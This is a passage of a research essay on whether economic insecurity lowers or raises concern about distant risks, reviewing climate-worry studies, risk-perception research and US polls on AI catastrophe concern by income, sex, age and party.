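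The panel is better evidence than the surveys of new people on whether hardship makes those who suffer it less concerned, and it suggests that the effect is small. Neither kind of study is strong evidence on whether a national recession lowers concern across the whole country, because thirty years of polls contain only four or five recessions, each under different political conditions. The European evidence helps by adding countries with different politics, but when a country also borrows, cuts spending and changes its government during a recession, the effect of the recession itself is hard to isolate.

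### Fear of a virus

The pandemic was a clearer test, since it frightened almost everyone within weeks and was unconnected to the politics of 2009. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 2,777 UK residents in April 2019 and with 1,858 of them again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown.

Opinion about climate change hardly changed. Answers to three of four questions about its seriousness showed no detectable change. On the fourth, which asked about its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. People became slightly more likely to accept that climate change was real and caused by humans. The sample was large enough for shifts of 0.07 points to be statistically significant, so the study would almost certainly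 have detected a large fall.

When respondents compared the two directly, 43% said COVID-19 was the bigger threat to the future of the UK and 42% said climate change. For the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

Attention to climate change did fall. Tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% of tweets with a UK location in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the following months. Tweets containing "covid" were only about 1.5% of the total, too few to have caused this drop by adding to the total while the number of climate tweets held steady. Unless the total number of tweets more than doubled, people were tweeting about the climate less.

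The school climate strikes and the Australian wildfires also happened between the two interviews, and might have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. But people who had heard of these events did not change their views more than people who hadn't. A more serious limitation is that the questions were about the reality and severity of climate change, which are closer to perceived likelihood and harm than to an emotion. Evensen and colleagues suggest that future studies measure feelings. The study is also better evidence about fear of illness than about loss of income, because the British government was paying most of the wages of furloughed workers and unemployment had barely risen by June 2020.

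Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. Weber, who had done the most to spread the hypothesis, was one of the researchers. An earlier version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), describes about 15,000 survey responses from New York, Dallas, Milan, Rome, Beijing and Shanghai, collected between December 2019 and August 2020, along with 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles.

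The table shows how answers in the six cities changed as COVID-19 spread. The figures come from the supplementary tables of the earlier version. Each is the change in the answer when the logarithm of daily cases rises by one, after controlling for income, age, sex, education, political views, city and date.

| Threat | Worry | Discussing it | Thinking about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy | +0.06 | +0.07 | +0.06 |
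| Jobs | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| Climate change | +0.01 | −0.004 (not significant) | −0.01 |
| Terrorism | +0.001 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.02 |

As COVID-19 cases rose, people thought less about climate change and terrorism but did not worry less about either. Worry about the economy and jobs rose as shops and factories closed. Sisco and colleagues concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

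The steady time trend in the model behind the table weakens this result. Climate worry fell along that trend by about 0.001 points a day, or between 0.1 and 0.4 points over the eight months, allowing for rounding. If the pandemic lowered climate worry gradually, instead of in step with each day's case count, the model would have attributed that fall to the trend. The British panel avoids this problem because it compared the same people before and during the pandemic, and it found almost no change.

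In a separate sample of 5,059 Americans in April 2020, people who were one point more worried about COVID-19 were 0.49 points more worried about climate change, but only 0.17 points more worried about the economy and 0.07 more about immigration. This must be partly because anxious people worry about many things, but if that were the only reason, the three figures would be closer together. People may also see the pandemic and climate change as similar kinds of danger. Survey participants in *Credible Threat* saw them as similar in many respects, but according to Sisco and colleagues, perceived similarity does not fully explain the link. Worry about the climate was only 0.02 points lower for each step up an eleven-step income scale, so the richest and poorest groups differed by less than 0.2.

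It is odd that attention to climate change could fall so far without worry falling too. In experiments that CU Boulder (2020) reports, directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even for a moment, made it seem more frightening and more worth preventing. Surveys may hide this effect because a pollster's question reminds people of the risk, and most people get no such reminder in ordinary life.

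Extreme hardship may affect climate concern more than lockdown did. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites evidence that climate worry falls during armed conflicts, though it calls the overall evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed.

### Prices and willingness to pay

The price rises after 2021 were a different kind of economic shock, because nearly everyone paid more for food and petrol but few people lost their jobs. American inflation reached about 9% in June 2022 while unemployment stayed below 4%. In August, Climate Advocacy Lab (2022), which collects polls for climate campaigners, reported from surveys by Yale and George Mason universities that voters had given global warming and clean energy a lower priority that year, as the economy and the coming elections took up their attention. Majorities of voters across the political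 spectrum still supported expanding clean energy.

Climate change fell in priority while support for climate policies held up, as would be expected if other issues were competing for voters' attention. The fall cannot be attributed to prices from these surveys alone, because abortion and other election issues were also competing for attention that summer. The surveys also did not follow the same voters over time, so it is unclear whether those who struggled most with prices were the ones who gave climate change a lower priority.

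Money worries need not compete with concern about a distant danger if people think the danger is costing them money. Ahead of the November 2026 congressional elections, Covering Climate Now's *Americans Care About Climate Change More Than You Think* reported that two in three Americans thought global warming was affecting the cost of living. Six in ten wanted to vote for a candidate who supported climate action. Someone who blames a higher home insurance bill on storms has a reason to care more about the climate when money is short. The figures don't show how many people reason this way, or whether they would accept higher prices to stop global warming.

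Willingness to pay for environmental protection seems more sensitive to economic worry than concern about climate change is. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the willingness to sacrifice* analysed a survey of Austrians in May 2020, just after the first wave of infections. Worry about the pandemic's economic effects was more strongly related to willingness to make sacrifices for the environment than worry about catching the virus was. People's values and environmental attitudes mattered much more than either. The people least willing to make sacrifices included both those who were very worried about the economic effects and those who were not worried at all. Perhaps many in the second group dismissed both the pandemic and climate change. The result for the very worried people fits the payday evidence on shortages of cash, but because the survey took place only once, it can't show that economic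 worry made anyone less willing to pay.

### Beyond climate change

Of these results, the fall in attention and rank during a crisis should apply best to other distant risks, because it depends on how many subjects a person can follow and how many issues a pollster lets them name rather than on anything particular to the climate. A government that responds to voters' top two issues could therefore neglect a distant risk in a recession even if the public fears it as much as ever.

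Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry by 2020, since attitudes tend to settle as people become familiar with a subject. They contrast this with the years after 2008, when earlier research, including some by Whitmarsh, found that the recession displaced climate concern. If they are right, concern about a newer risk, such as an AI catastrophe, could fall further in a recession than climate concern did in 2020. Familiarity is a plausible explanation for the difference, but it is untested because the earlier studies used different designs and the British panel had no comparable survey from 2008.

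People's willingness to accept costs probably depends on when they have to pay. Families bear most of the cost of cutting emissions through higher prices and taxes, which they notice at once. A rule that makes companies test a product before selling it costs most households nothing they can see that month. A recession could therefore weaken support for a carbon tax without affecting support for the testing rule.

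## Why people with less may fear more

A cleaner who rents a flat beside a chemical plant is more likely to breathe in a leak than the plant's director, who lives across town. She has no savings to pay for a long illness or a move. She has no say in how the plant stores its chemicals, and she may doubt that the people in charge would tell her the truth. Any of these could make her more afraid of a leak than the director is, even if both have read the same safety report. Researchers who study how people judge danger have found many differences of this kind, contrary to the idea that secure people worry more.

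### Harm at work and in drinking water

In 2021, 36% of workers who found it very difficult to get by on their income were very worried about harm from their work, compared with 9% of those living comfortably, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022). Gallup conducted the poll for the foundation, a British charity, and interviewed 125,911 people in 121 countries. Interviewers asked people how worried they were that hazards such as traffic, crime or their work could seriously harm them, and whether these hazards had harmed them recently.

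Much of this gap reflects real danger. In the past two years, 25% of the first group and 9% of the second had been seriously harmed by their work. If the share who were very worried had equalled the share harmed in each group, the gap would have been 16 points instead of 27. Differences in people's means to recover could explain the other 11 points, since a roofer without sick pay has more to fear from a broken arm than one whose employer keeps paying him. People in financial trouble may also be more anxious about everything, and a single interview can't separate that general anxiety from the fear of being unable to recover.

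Workers in poorer countries also worry more. *The Quiet Hazards* (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2026) reports that 60% of workers in low-income countries worried about harm at work in the 2025 poll, compared with 35% in high-income ones. The Foundation combined worry about ten everyday hazards into an index from 0 to 100. The table shows the average score for people whom Gallup classed as suffering, struggling or thriving, based on how they rated their present and future lives.

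| Country income group | Suffering | Struggling | Thriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 55 | 53 | 51 |
| Lower-middle | 37 | 41 | 45 |
| Upper-middle | 53 | 47 | 43 |
| High | 45 | 38 | 32 |

In three of the four country income groups, people who rate their lives more highly worry less. In lower-middle-income countries they worry more, mainly because of a few large countries such as India, Egypt and Nigeria, although people there reported about the same amount of harm however they rated their lives. The Foundation suggests that a new middle class is more aware of how much it has to lose. Hall and Jones similarly argue that a better life is worth more to protect, so in some countries this effect could cancel out the tendency for worry to fall as life improves.

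Exposure to a danger can also make people less worried about it. Among people harmed by a wildfire, 60% were very worried about wildfires, compared with 42% of those who also knew someone else harmed by one. The Foundation thinks people may come to treat a danger as normal when everyone around them shares it.

Research on drinking water provides a closer test of the role of money, because it separates money from schooling. In *Self-reported anticipated harm from drinking water across 141 countries*, Miller, Staddon and colleagues (2024) analysed the answers of about 148,000 people in the 2019 poll. People who found it difficult to get by were 4 percentage points more likely than others to expect serious harm from their water within two years. The gap grew to 6 points after controls for sex, education and living in a city, because university graduates, who are less often short of money, were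 more likely to expect harm than people with little schooling. In high-income countries, where schooling made little difference, the gap was 14 points before any controls.

Worry about climate change does not follow this pattern. The 2023 poll asked nearly 147,000 people how much of a threat climate change would be over the next 20 years. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2024 Report* (2024) found that feeling very threatened was not meaningfully linked to people's feelings about their income or their ability to afford basic needs. The analysis controlled for worry about severe weather, which may have removed part of the effect of money, since a family that can't afford to repair its roof has more reason to fear storms. Still, climate change is more like an AI catastrophe than unsafe water is, so the result is a reason not to assume that fear of everyday hazards extends to distant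 ones.

### The white male effect

The best-known research on power and fear began with sex and race. In the winter of 1992–93, interviewers telephoned 1,512 Americans and asked them to rate the health risks to the American public from 25 hazards, including cigarettes, suntanning and nuclear waste, on a scale from 1 (almost none) to 4 (high). Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994), in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, found that the average rating was 2.8 among white men, 3.1 among both white women and nonwhite men, and 3.3 among nonwhite women. Since nonwhite men and women gave similar ratings, biological differences between the sexes could hardly explain the pattern.

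To find which white men accounted for the difference, Flynn and colleagues then removed white men from the sample, starting with the lowest scorer, until the rest had the same average as everyone else. They removed 246 men, or 40% of the white men in the survey (later papers usually say about 30%). These men were richer and better educated than the other respondents, and 48% of them trusted government and industry to manage the risks of technology, compared with 31% of the others. They were also more likely to feel in control of risks to their own health. Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men may see less danger because they control many technologies and benefit from them, while women and nonwhite men are more vulnerable and have less power.

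The procedure does not show that these 246 men are a distinct type, because setting aside enough low scorers would bring any below-average group up to the average. Another 124 people scored in the same low range, and 101 of them were white women.

The study is also weaker evidence about material security than its fame suggests. The correlation between being a white man and perceiving less risk was 0.33, so being a white man accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings. Controlling for income, education, felt control over health risks, politics and other traits reduced the correlation only to 0.31. So white men did not see less risk simply because they had more money or felt more in control. The paper does not report how strongly income itself was related to perceived risk, and it does not control for trust.

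Later surveys found the same pattern, but less consistently. Finucane, Slovic and colleagues (2000), in *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, surveyed about 1,200 Americans and found that white men's ratings again differed from those of other groups, though Asian men gave similar ratings for some hazards. Branden Johnson, a risk researcher, compared four studies and found that their results differed on how large the gap was and whether it applied to all white men or only some.

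Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) tested the explanation more directly by asking 1,192 Americans how vulnerable they felt and whether environmental burdens fell unfairly on some communities. People who felt vulnerable and saw injustice rated hazards as riskier, but these feelings did not fully account for the differences in ratings by race and sex. Fear of hazards may also lead people to describe themselves as vulnerable, rather than the other way around.

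### Cultural identity

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues proposed a different cause in *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*. They argue that people dismiss claims of danger that threaten the standing of their own group. A man who admires business success and thinks society needs clear ranks may hear "factories are poisoning the river" as an attack on people like him, and look for reasons to doubt it. In their survey of about 1,800 Americans, the white men who saw little environmental risk were mostly those with individualist and hierarchical outlooks, meaning they thought people should look after themselves without government interference and accepted unequal ranks.

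The two explanations lead to different predictions about a struggling white mechanic with strongly individualist and hierarchical views. He should worry more than a rich man who shares his outlook if vulnerability drives fear, but about as little if identity does. The data from Flynn and colleagues fit both explanations, since the 246 men were richer and also more likely to say that the country had gone too far in pushing equal rights (43% against 31%). Identity better explains why many men who are not rich see little risk. But outlook may depend partly on security, as Inglehart thought, so a study that controls for outlook could remove some of the effect of money.

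### Why trust can work both ways

In January 2014 a chemical leaked from a storage tank into a West Virginia river that supplied tap water to about 300,000 people. According to *Public response to the 2014 chemical spill in West Virginia*, people with household incomes under $15,000 had 2.4 times the odds of thinking that drinking the water was very likely to make them sick, compared with people with household incomes above $100,000. If 45% of the richest group thought so, 66% of the poorest would. This estimate is imprecise, and the true odds ratio could be barely above 1. The result for savings was clearer. People who could keep up their standard of living without income for no more than two months had 1.9 times the odds of thinking this, compared with people who could do so for over a year.

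Living in the affected counties made no significant difference, so exposure does not explain much here. Distrust of the company and officials could, but a study would have to measure it to find out.

Miller and colleagues come closest to testing whether trust explains the effect of wealth, though only by comparing countries. GDP per head alone explained 47% of the variation between countries in how many people expected harm from their water. Once they controlled for perceived government corruption, past harm and several other factors, GDP had no detectable effect. The share of people expecting harm would be about 17 percentage points lower in a country scoring 80 on the 100-point Corruption Perceptions Index, where higher scores mean less corruption, than in one scoring 60. This supports the idea that much of the effect of wealth works through trust. It doesn't prove it, because poverty also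 acts through past harm, and because 62% of the people who expected harm also thought their government did a good job of keeping water safe.

Trust does not always reduce worry. In *Consumers' Trust in Different Sources of Information Related to Food Hazards*, Brazilians who trusted the government worried less about pesticides and genetically modified food but more about heavy metals. One explanation is that people who trust an authority believe its warnings as well as its reassurances. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone who trusts AI companies might therefore worry more about extinction than someone who thinks the warnings are advertising.

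### Using AI and regulating it

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues applied Kahan's approach to AI in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023). In May 2021 they surveyed 3,524 US adults online, along with 425 students finishing a graduate course in AI. They measured individualism, egalitarianism, risk aversion and distrust of technology, then asked whether AI should be used, "carefully managed" and regulated by the government.

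People who distrusted technology were less supportive of using AI and individualists were more supportive, as other research on technology would suggest. But egalitarian and risk-averse people also tended to be more supportive, which is the reverse of the usual pattern for technologies such as nuclear power. In 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, people may not yet have linked AI to their political identities. YouGov has found that liberals have since become much more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity, which suggests that this has changed.

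Richer people saw more benefit in AI for themselves and were more supportive of its use, as the vulnerability explanation predicts. But they were also more in favour of careful management and government regulation. Older and more conservative people were wary of AI but less supportive of regulating it. They may trust the government no more than the companies, but the survey did not measure trust in government.

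People's expected benefit from AI strongly predicted whether they wanted it used but hardly predicted whether they wanted it regulated. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' statistical model explained 20% of the variation in support for regulation. Removing the effect of expected benefit reduced this to 19%, while removing the effect of the four values reduced it to 8%. So telling people what AI will do for their incomes might change whether they want it without changing whether they want rules for it. However, the survey described everyday uses such as spam filters and diagnosis, and people may think differently about regulation meant to prevent a catastrophe.

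### What vulnerability predicts for AI

A simple formula shows how far exposure and the means to recover can take the argument. The loss a person should expect from a hazard, after any recovery, is

W = p · D · (1 − R)

where p is the chance that it reaches them, D is the damage and R is the share of the damage they can repair. Suppose a flood would ruin $4,000 of possessions. A caretaker in a basement flat faces a 10% chance of this each year and could replace a quarter of what he lost, so W is $300. An accountant on a hill faces a 5% chance and has insurance for 90%, so W is $20.

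Human extinction removes these differences. Nobody could recover from it, so R is zero for everyone, and the caretaker and the accountant are equally likely to die in it. They could still differ in how likely they think it is. Similarly, *Boil water notices as health-risk communication*, a study of the 2021 winter storm that cut off water to many Texans, found that people with lower family incomes thought they were more likely to catch a disease from the water, but did not think the disease would be more severe.

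As income rises, worry about extinction should therefore fall, and worry about AI in general, which includes fraud and lost jobs, should fall more steeply. Theories of changing values and the simple claim about scarcity predict instead that concern about a distant catastrophe rises with security.

The effect should also be stronger for hazards that other people impose than for those people choose, because control and trust matter more when someone else makes the decisions. AI risk is mostly imposed, since people can refuse to use a chatbot but can't opt out of living in a world with AI. Support for this prediction is thin. In the survey by Flynn and colleagues, the gap between white men and everyone else was among the widest for nuclear waste, but also for suntanning and alcohol, which people choose. That survey comparison was by sex and race, not income. A direct test would compare how concern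 varies with income across many hazards in the same survey.

If poorer people worry more because they are less trusting, the income gap in worry should shrink among people with equal trust in those in charge. In an invented example, 30% of poorer people and 50% of richer people trust AI companies and the government to keep AI safe. At every income level, 40% of those who trust them are worried about catastrophe, compared with 70% of those who don't. Overall, 61% of poorer people and 55% of richer people are then worried, and this 6-point gap disappears once researchers control for trust. If Kahan and colleagues are right, controlling for cultural outlook could also remove the gap, so a survey would need to measure both trust and cultural outlook.

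Poorer people may worry about a danger more than richer people do and still rank it lower among the risks they face. In 2021, people in lower-income households were less likely than people in richer households to name COVID-19 as the greatest risk to their safety, although the pandemic hurt them more financially. They may have feared the virus as much as richer people did but feared crime or other illnesses more.

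## Concern about AI by income within countries

Some of the explanations so far predict that richer people worry more about an AI catastrophe, and others predict that they worry less. Testing them takes a poll that includes a question about catastrophe and reports the answers by income, and many polls that include the question don't report income. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But the tables that CBS News/YouGov (2026) published from a May poll of 2,064 adults about AI have columns for sex, age, ideology, party, race and education (for white people only), and none for income. The Argument, which published Jain's poll on extinction, makes its full tables available only to paying subscribers.

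### Fear of extinction

YouGov (2026) again asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, interviewing 1,099 adult citizens between March 31 and April 2. Among people with family incomes under $50,000, 49% were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 44% of those between $50,000 and $100,000 and 43% of those above $100,000.

The poorest group had 410 people and the richest 254, so after weighting, the margin of error on the 6-point gap is about 10 points. Poorer Americans may therefore be about as worried as richer ones, or a good deal more worried, but they are unlikely to be less worried by more than about 4 points. This is evidence against the simple claim that concern rises with security.

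Income made a clearer difference to the share of people who were unconcerned. In the poorest group, 32% were not very or not at all concerned, compared with 46% in the richest, a gap unlikely to be due to chance alone. The poorest group also answered "not sure" more often (20% against 11%). Among people who gave an opinion, 60% of the poorest group and 48% of the richest were concerned. Excluding unsure people gives a better comparison if they would split like the rest of their group when pressed, but some of them may never have thought about the question.

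The pattern by education was much the same. Among people without a college degree, 46% were concerned and 32% unconcerned, compared with 43% and 48% of graduates. People without degrees usually earn less, and YouGov did not show income and education together, so the poll results don't separate their effects. Race could also explain part of the difference between income groups. Hispanic (27%) and Black (25%) respondents were far more likely than white ones (14%) to be very concerned. If Black and Hispanic people made up 40% of the poorest group and 20% of the richest, race alone would account for more than 2 of the 7 points between the share of the poorest group who were very concerned (22%) and the share of the richest (15%).

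Question wording affects reported concern more than income does. In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, a combined share 28 points higher than YouGov found in the spring. A threat to survival is a milder idea than the end of the human race, which YouGov asked about, and Quinnipiac's poll followed a series of warnings about rogue AI agents. YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 18% chose, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. If poorer people are more often unsure, a poll that offers this option could find a different income gradient from one that does not.

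Only one result leans towards the simple claim. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and the richest group was 6 points more likely than the poorest to pick AI. This was partly because richer people picked more causes. The poorest group named 2.0 on average and 14% said they didn't know, while the richest named 2.2 and 6% didn't know. If the poorest group had named as many causes as the richest, in the same proportions, about 16% would have picked AI instead of 15%. The remaining gap of about 5 points is well within the margin of error. The question also measures how AI ranks against nuclear war or a pandemic, so someone who thinks all three unlikely may still pick AI.

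### Nearer harms

In its spring 2026 poll, YouGov also asked about 15 nearer-term harms from AI, putting each to a random subsample of roughly 700 people. The table shows eight of these harms alongside extinction. "Concerned" combines "very concerned" and "somewhat concerned" responses.

| Possible result of AI | Concerned, under $50,000 | Concerned, over $100,000 | Not sure, under $50,000 | Not sure, over $100,000 |
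|---|---|---|---|---|
| More dependence on technology | 72% | 86% | 14% | 4% |
| More bias in society | 61% | 73% | 22% | 11% |
| Fewer face-to-face meetings | 73% | 84% | 12% | 5% |
| Power concentrated in technology companies | 71% | 82% | 18% | 9% |
| Harmful weapons | 68% | 78% | 15% | 9% |
| Help for criminals | 65% | 74% | 22% | 11% |
| Worse mental health | 73% | 75% | 14% | 8% |
| Human jobs replaced | 74% | 74% | 9% | 8% |
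| End of the human race | 49% | 43% | 20% | 11% |

Richer people were more concerned about most of the nearer harms, but largely because fewer of them were unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, the gap between the two groups was at most 6 points for every harm except extinction, where the poorer group was 12 points more concerned. So the answers don't reflect a greater anxiety among poorer people about everything to do with AI. A researcher who asked only about weapons might conclude that material security makes people worry more about AI, while one who asked only about extinction might conclude the opposite.

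### Worry about AI in general

In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults, the share who were very concerned about AI was 9 points lower in households with incomes over $200,000 than in those under $50,000. The share was 39% in both the $50,000–$100,000 and $100,000–$200,000 bands, almost the same as in the lowest band. When people who were somewhat concerned are included, the share was slightly higher in the two middle bands (84% and 83%) than in the lowest (79%) or highest (76%). If about 400 respondents were in the lowest band and 150 in the highest, the 9-point gap in strong concern would be within the margin of error of about 11 points.

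Rasmussen Reports found a steeper gradient in a 2025 poll of 1,067 likely voters, run with the Heartland Institute, a free-market campaign group. The share who were very concerned about AI was 35%, 33%, 24% and 15% across the same four bands, from poorest to richest. The top band had only 31 people, but among everyone above $100,000 the share was still 23%, 12 points below the poorest group. The margin of error on that gap is about 7 points before weighting. Party and education can explain little of the gradient. Kamala Harris's share of the 2024 vote was between 43% and 45% in every band, and voters with a high school diploma, a college degree and a graduate degree were almost equally likely to be very concerned. But this is again a gradient in strong concern, since 71% of the poorest group and 69% of those above $100,000 were at least somewhat concerned.

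The largest of these surveys is Pulse, for which the research organisation Rethink Priorities interviewed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. The organisation asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the effects AI might have on them and on society. Over half worried only a little (37%) or not at all (19%). Worry was higher among people with lower household incomes, women and Democrats. The income finding deserves more weight than a difference of a few points between YouGov's groups, because a sample this large can detect income gaps that most polls would miss.

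About half of Pulse's respondents also rated statements about AI from −3 (disagree) to +3 (agree). The average rating for the statement that AI poses significant danger was 1.2. Rethink Priorities reported that older people, women and Democrats agreed more with statements about risk, but it did not mention income. Perhaps income is linked more closely to everyday worry than to belief in severe danger, as one would expect if poorer people worry mainly about what AI will do to them personally. The omission is weak evidence for this, because Rethink Priorities might not have thought a small difference by income was worth describing.

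These comparisons do not control for other traits. Travis M.'s regression did, and it detected no effect of household income. With 403 respondents, the margin of error on the effect of one standard deviation of income is at least 0.1 standard deviations of concern. He would probably have missed effects as small as the 0.02 to 0.08 that Franzen and his colleagues found in their environmental surveys. His result makes a large effect of income unlikely but is compatible with a modest one in either direction.

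### Expected harm and benefit

Income is linked much more closely to what people expect to gain from AI. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's release. They found that 59% of people in households earning over $100,000 supported developing AI, compared with 33% in households earning under $30,000. Higher earners were still more positive in a more recent Fox News poll, in which 54% of voters in households earning at least $100,000 had a favourable opinion of AI, compared with 43% of all voters.

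In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 25% of the poorest group expected AI to have a positive effect on their own lives, compared with 44% of the richest. The gap was smaller for negative effects, which 29% of the poorest and 24% of the richest expected. The poorest group was more likely to expect no effect or to be unsure.

Quinnipiac's question about daily life gives people less room for that answer, because it asks whether AI will do more good than harm or more harm than good. The table shows the answers from Quinnipiac's polls in April 2025 (1,562 respondents) and March 2026.

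| Household income | More harm, 2025 | More harm, 2026 | More good, 2025 | More good, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 59% | 60% | 26% | 26% |
| $50,000–100,000 | 46% | 55% | 36% | 38% |
| $100,000–200,000 | 37% | 55% | 49% | 37% |
| Over $200,000 | 30% | 41% | 60% | 52% |

Views in the poorest group hardly changed in the year between the polls, while every other group became more pessimistic. The biggest change was in households earning between $100,000 and $200,000, where the share expecting more harm rose by 18 points. Even if that band had only 250 people in each poll, this rise would exceed the margin of error of about 11 points. The share expecting more harm also rose more among white-collar workers (from 36% to 50%) than among blue-collar workers (from 54% to 59%). Over the same year, the share of adults expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. The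 gap between the poorest and richest bands narrowed from 29 points to 19, though this change could be due to chance.

People on high incomes are less worried than people on low incomes about AI in health care, but equally worried about AI in education. In March 2026, 54% of the poorest group and 29% of the richest expected AI to do more harm than good in health care, while 62% of both groups expected this in education. The gap in health care might exist because wealthier people can more easily pay for treatments that AI helps to discover. Concern about education might be equal because children from rich and poor families are similarly tempted to have chatbots write their essays.

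Using AI may also make people more optimistic about it. In April 2025, 42% of the poorest group never used AI tools and 10% used them very often, compared with 14% and 35% of the richest group. Among all adults, 57% of those who never used AI expected it to do more harm than good, compared with 17% of those who used it very often. Based on these figures, if expectations depended only on how often people used AI, 48% of the poorest group and 35% of the richest would have expected more harm than good. That gap of 13 points is less than half the actual gap of 29.

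Even 13 points probably overstates the effect of using AI. Frequent users tend to be richer, so some of their optimism may come from their income or jobs. People who expect AI to harm them may also avoid it. A trial that gave randomly chosen people free access to a good AI tool, with some training, could separate the effect of use from these other factors.

### Income compared with sex, age and party

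The next table shows the gaps between groups in five sets of answers, in percentage points. A positive number means that the first group named in the column heading was more concerned or expected more harm. The income column compares people with incomes under $50,000 with those over $100,000 in the YouGov and Rasmussen polls and over $200,000 in the Quinnipiac polls. For age, the Quinnipiac rows compare baby boomers with Generation Z, and the others compare people aged 65 and over with those under 30.

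| Question and poll | Poorer minus richer | Women minus men | Democrats minus Republicans | Older minus younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ending humanity, at least somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2026) | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| AI in general, very concerned (Quinnipiac University, 2026) | 9 | 12 | 21 | 4 |
| AI in general, very concerned (Rasmussen Reports, 2025) | 12 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University, 2025) | 29 | 14 | 4 | 9 |
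| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University, 2026) | 19 | 12 | 7 | 3 |

When people judge what AI will do to their daily lives, the widest gap is by income. When Quinnipiac asked how concerned they were, party and sex mattered more. The income gap in Rasmussen's poll was wider than the other gaps, but the two polls were a year apart and party differences may have grown. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

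Politics has also changed concern about extinction faster than household finances could have. YouGov found a 19-point rise among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but no comparable rise among conservatives. Changes in American incomes could not explain that difference. The more likely causes are who leads the country, who is associated with the AI companies, and what liberals and conservatives read.

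The age gap has changed even more. In YouGov's second poll of 2023, concern about AI ending humanity was 30 points higher among adults under 30 than among people aged 65 and over. By spring 2026 the gap was gone, with 43% of the younger group and 44% of the older group concerned. The groups are small and the 2023 poll asked the question in a different context, but sampling error cannot explain the disappearance of a 30-point gap. The change is hard to explain with a traditional account of values, because how secure people were growing up did not change between 2023 and 2026.

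Views of AI can also shift across the whole population within months. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In December 2022, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, 38% were more concerned than excited. The share rose to 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since. This 14-point rise in eight months is larger than most of the income gaps in concern, and it must have come mainly from what people heard about AI or saw it do.

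### Which explanation fits

The polls do not show worry about AI in general falling more steeply with income than worry about extinction, as it should if exposure to harm drove concern. The gap in strong concern between the poorest and richest groups was 9 points for AI in general in Quinnipiac's poll and 7 points for extinction in YouGov's, and the difference between these gaps is far too small to be meaningful. Job loss is the nearer harm that best fits the prediction, with about 50% of the poorest group and 41% of the richest very concerned about it. Fears of crime and weapons do not fit the prediction.

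Distrust explains little of the difference in concern between income groups, because some of the most relevant kinds of distrust hardly vary with income. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 45% of the poorest group and 48% of the richest thought that the people leading AI development did not represent their interests. In YouGov's poll, about a third of every income group did not trust AI at all to make ethical decisions. Poorer people were much more likely to distrust the accuracy of what AI tells them (36% of the poorest group hardly ever trusted it, compared with 17% of the richest), but doubting AI's accuracy is not an obvious reason to fear that it will end humanity.

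Inglehart's theory fits the nearer harms slightly better. Bias, concentrated power and fewer face-to-face meetings are the kinds of concern he expected secure people to have, and richer respondents were more concerned about all three. He might also regard extinction as a question of physical safety, which insecure people should care about more. However, weapons and crime are also questions of physical safety, and richer respondents were more concerned about them. Much of the pattern disappears when unsure respondents are left out, so it only weakly supports any theory of values.

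Scarcity could explain why poorer people were more often unsure, because money worries could have kept them from thinking about AI, as the attention theory predicts. But schooling or familiarity with the subject could produce the same answers. People without degrees were also more often unsure than graduates, by about the same margin, and the poorer group was also more often unsure whether AI will ever become conscious.

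Expected benefit varies more with income than the other possible explanations do. It probably explains some of the income gap in concern about extinction, but it would need a very strong effect to explain all of it. In YouGov's spring poll, the share expecting AI to improve their own lives was 19 points higher in the richest group than in the poorest. For that to produce the whole 6-point gap in concern, people who expect to benefit would have to be about 32 points less concerned about extinction than everyone else. By comparison, liberals and conservatives differed by 17 points in 2026. Expected benefit probably explains much more of the gap in whether people think AI will do more harm than good, because the two questions are nearly the same.

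These expectations matter more for Jones's argument that poorer people should be more willing to gamble on AI, because the argument depends on everyone sharing in the gains. If only a quarter of poorer Americans expect AI to improve their lives, most of them see little to gain from the gamble.

Some of the remaining gap in concern may come from how people read the question. Poorer respondents were no more likely than richer ones to pick AI as a cause of extinction in 2025, yet they were somewhat more concerned about it in 2026. That would happen if richer people more often based their concern on how likely they thought extinction was. Checking this would require asking the same people how likely they think extinction is and how much they worry about it, then reporting both answers by income and education.

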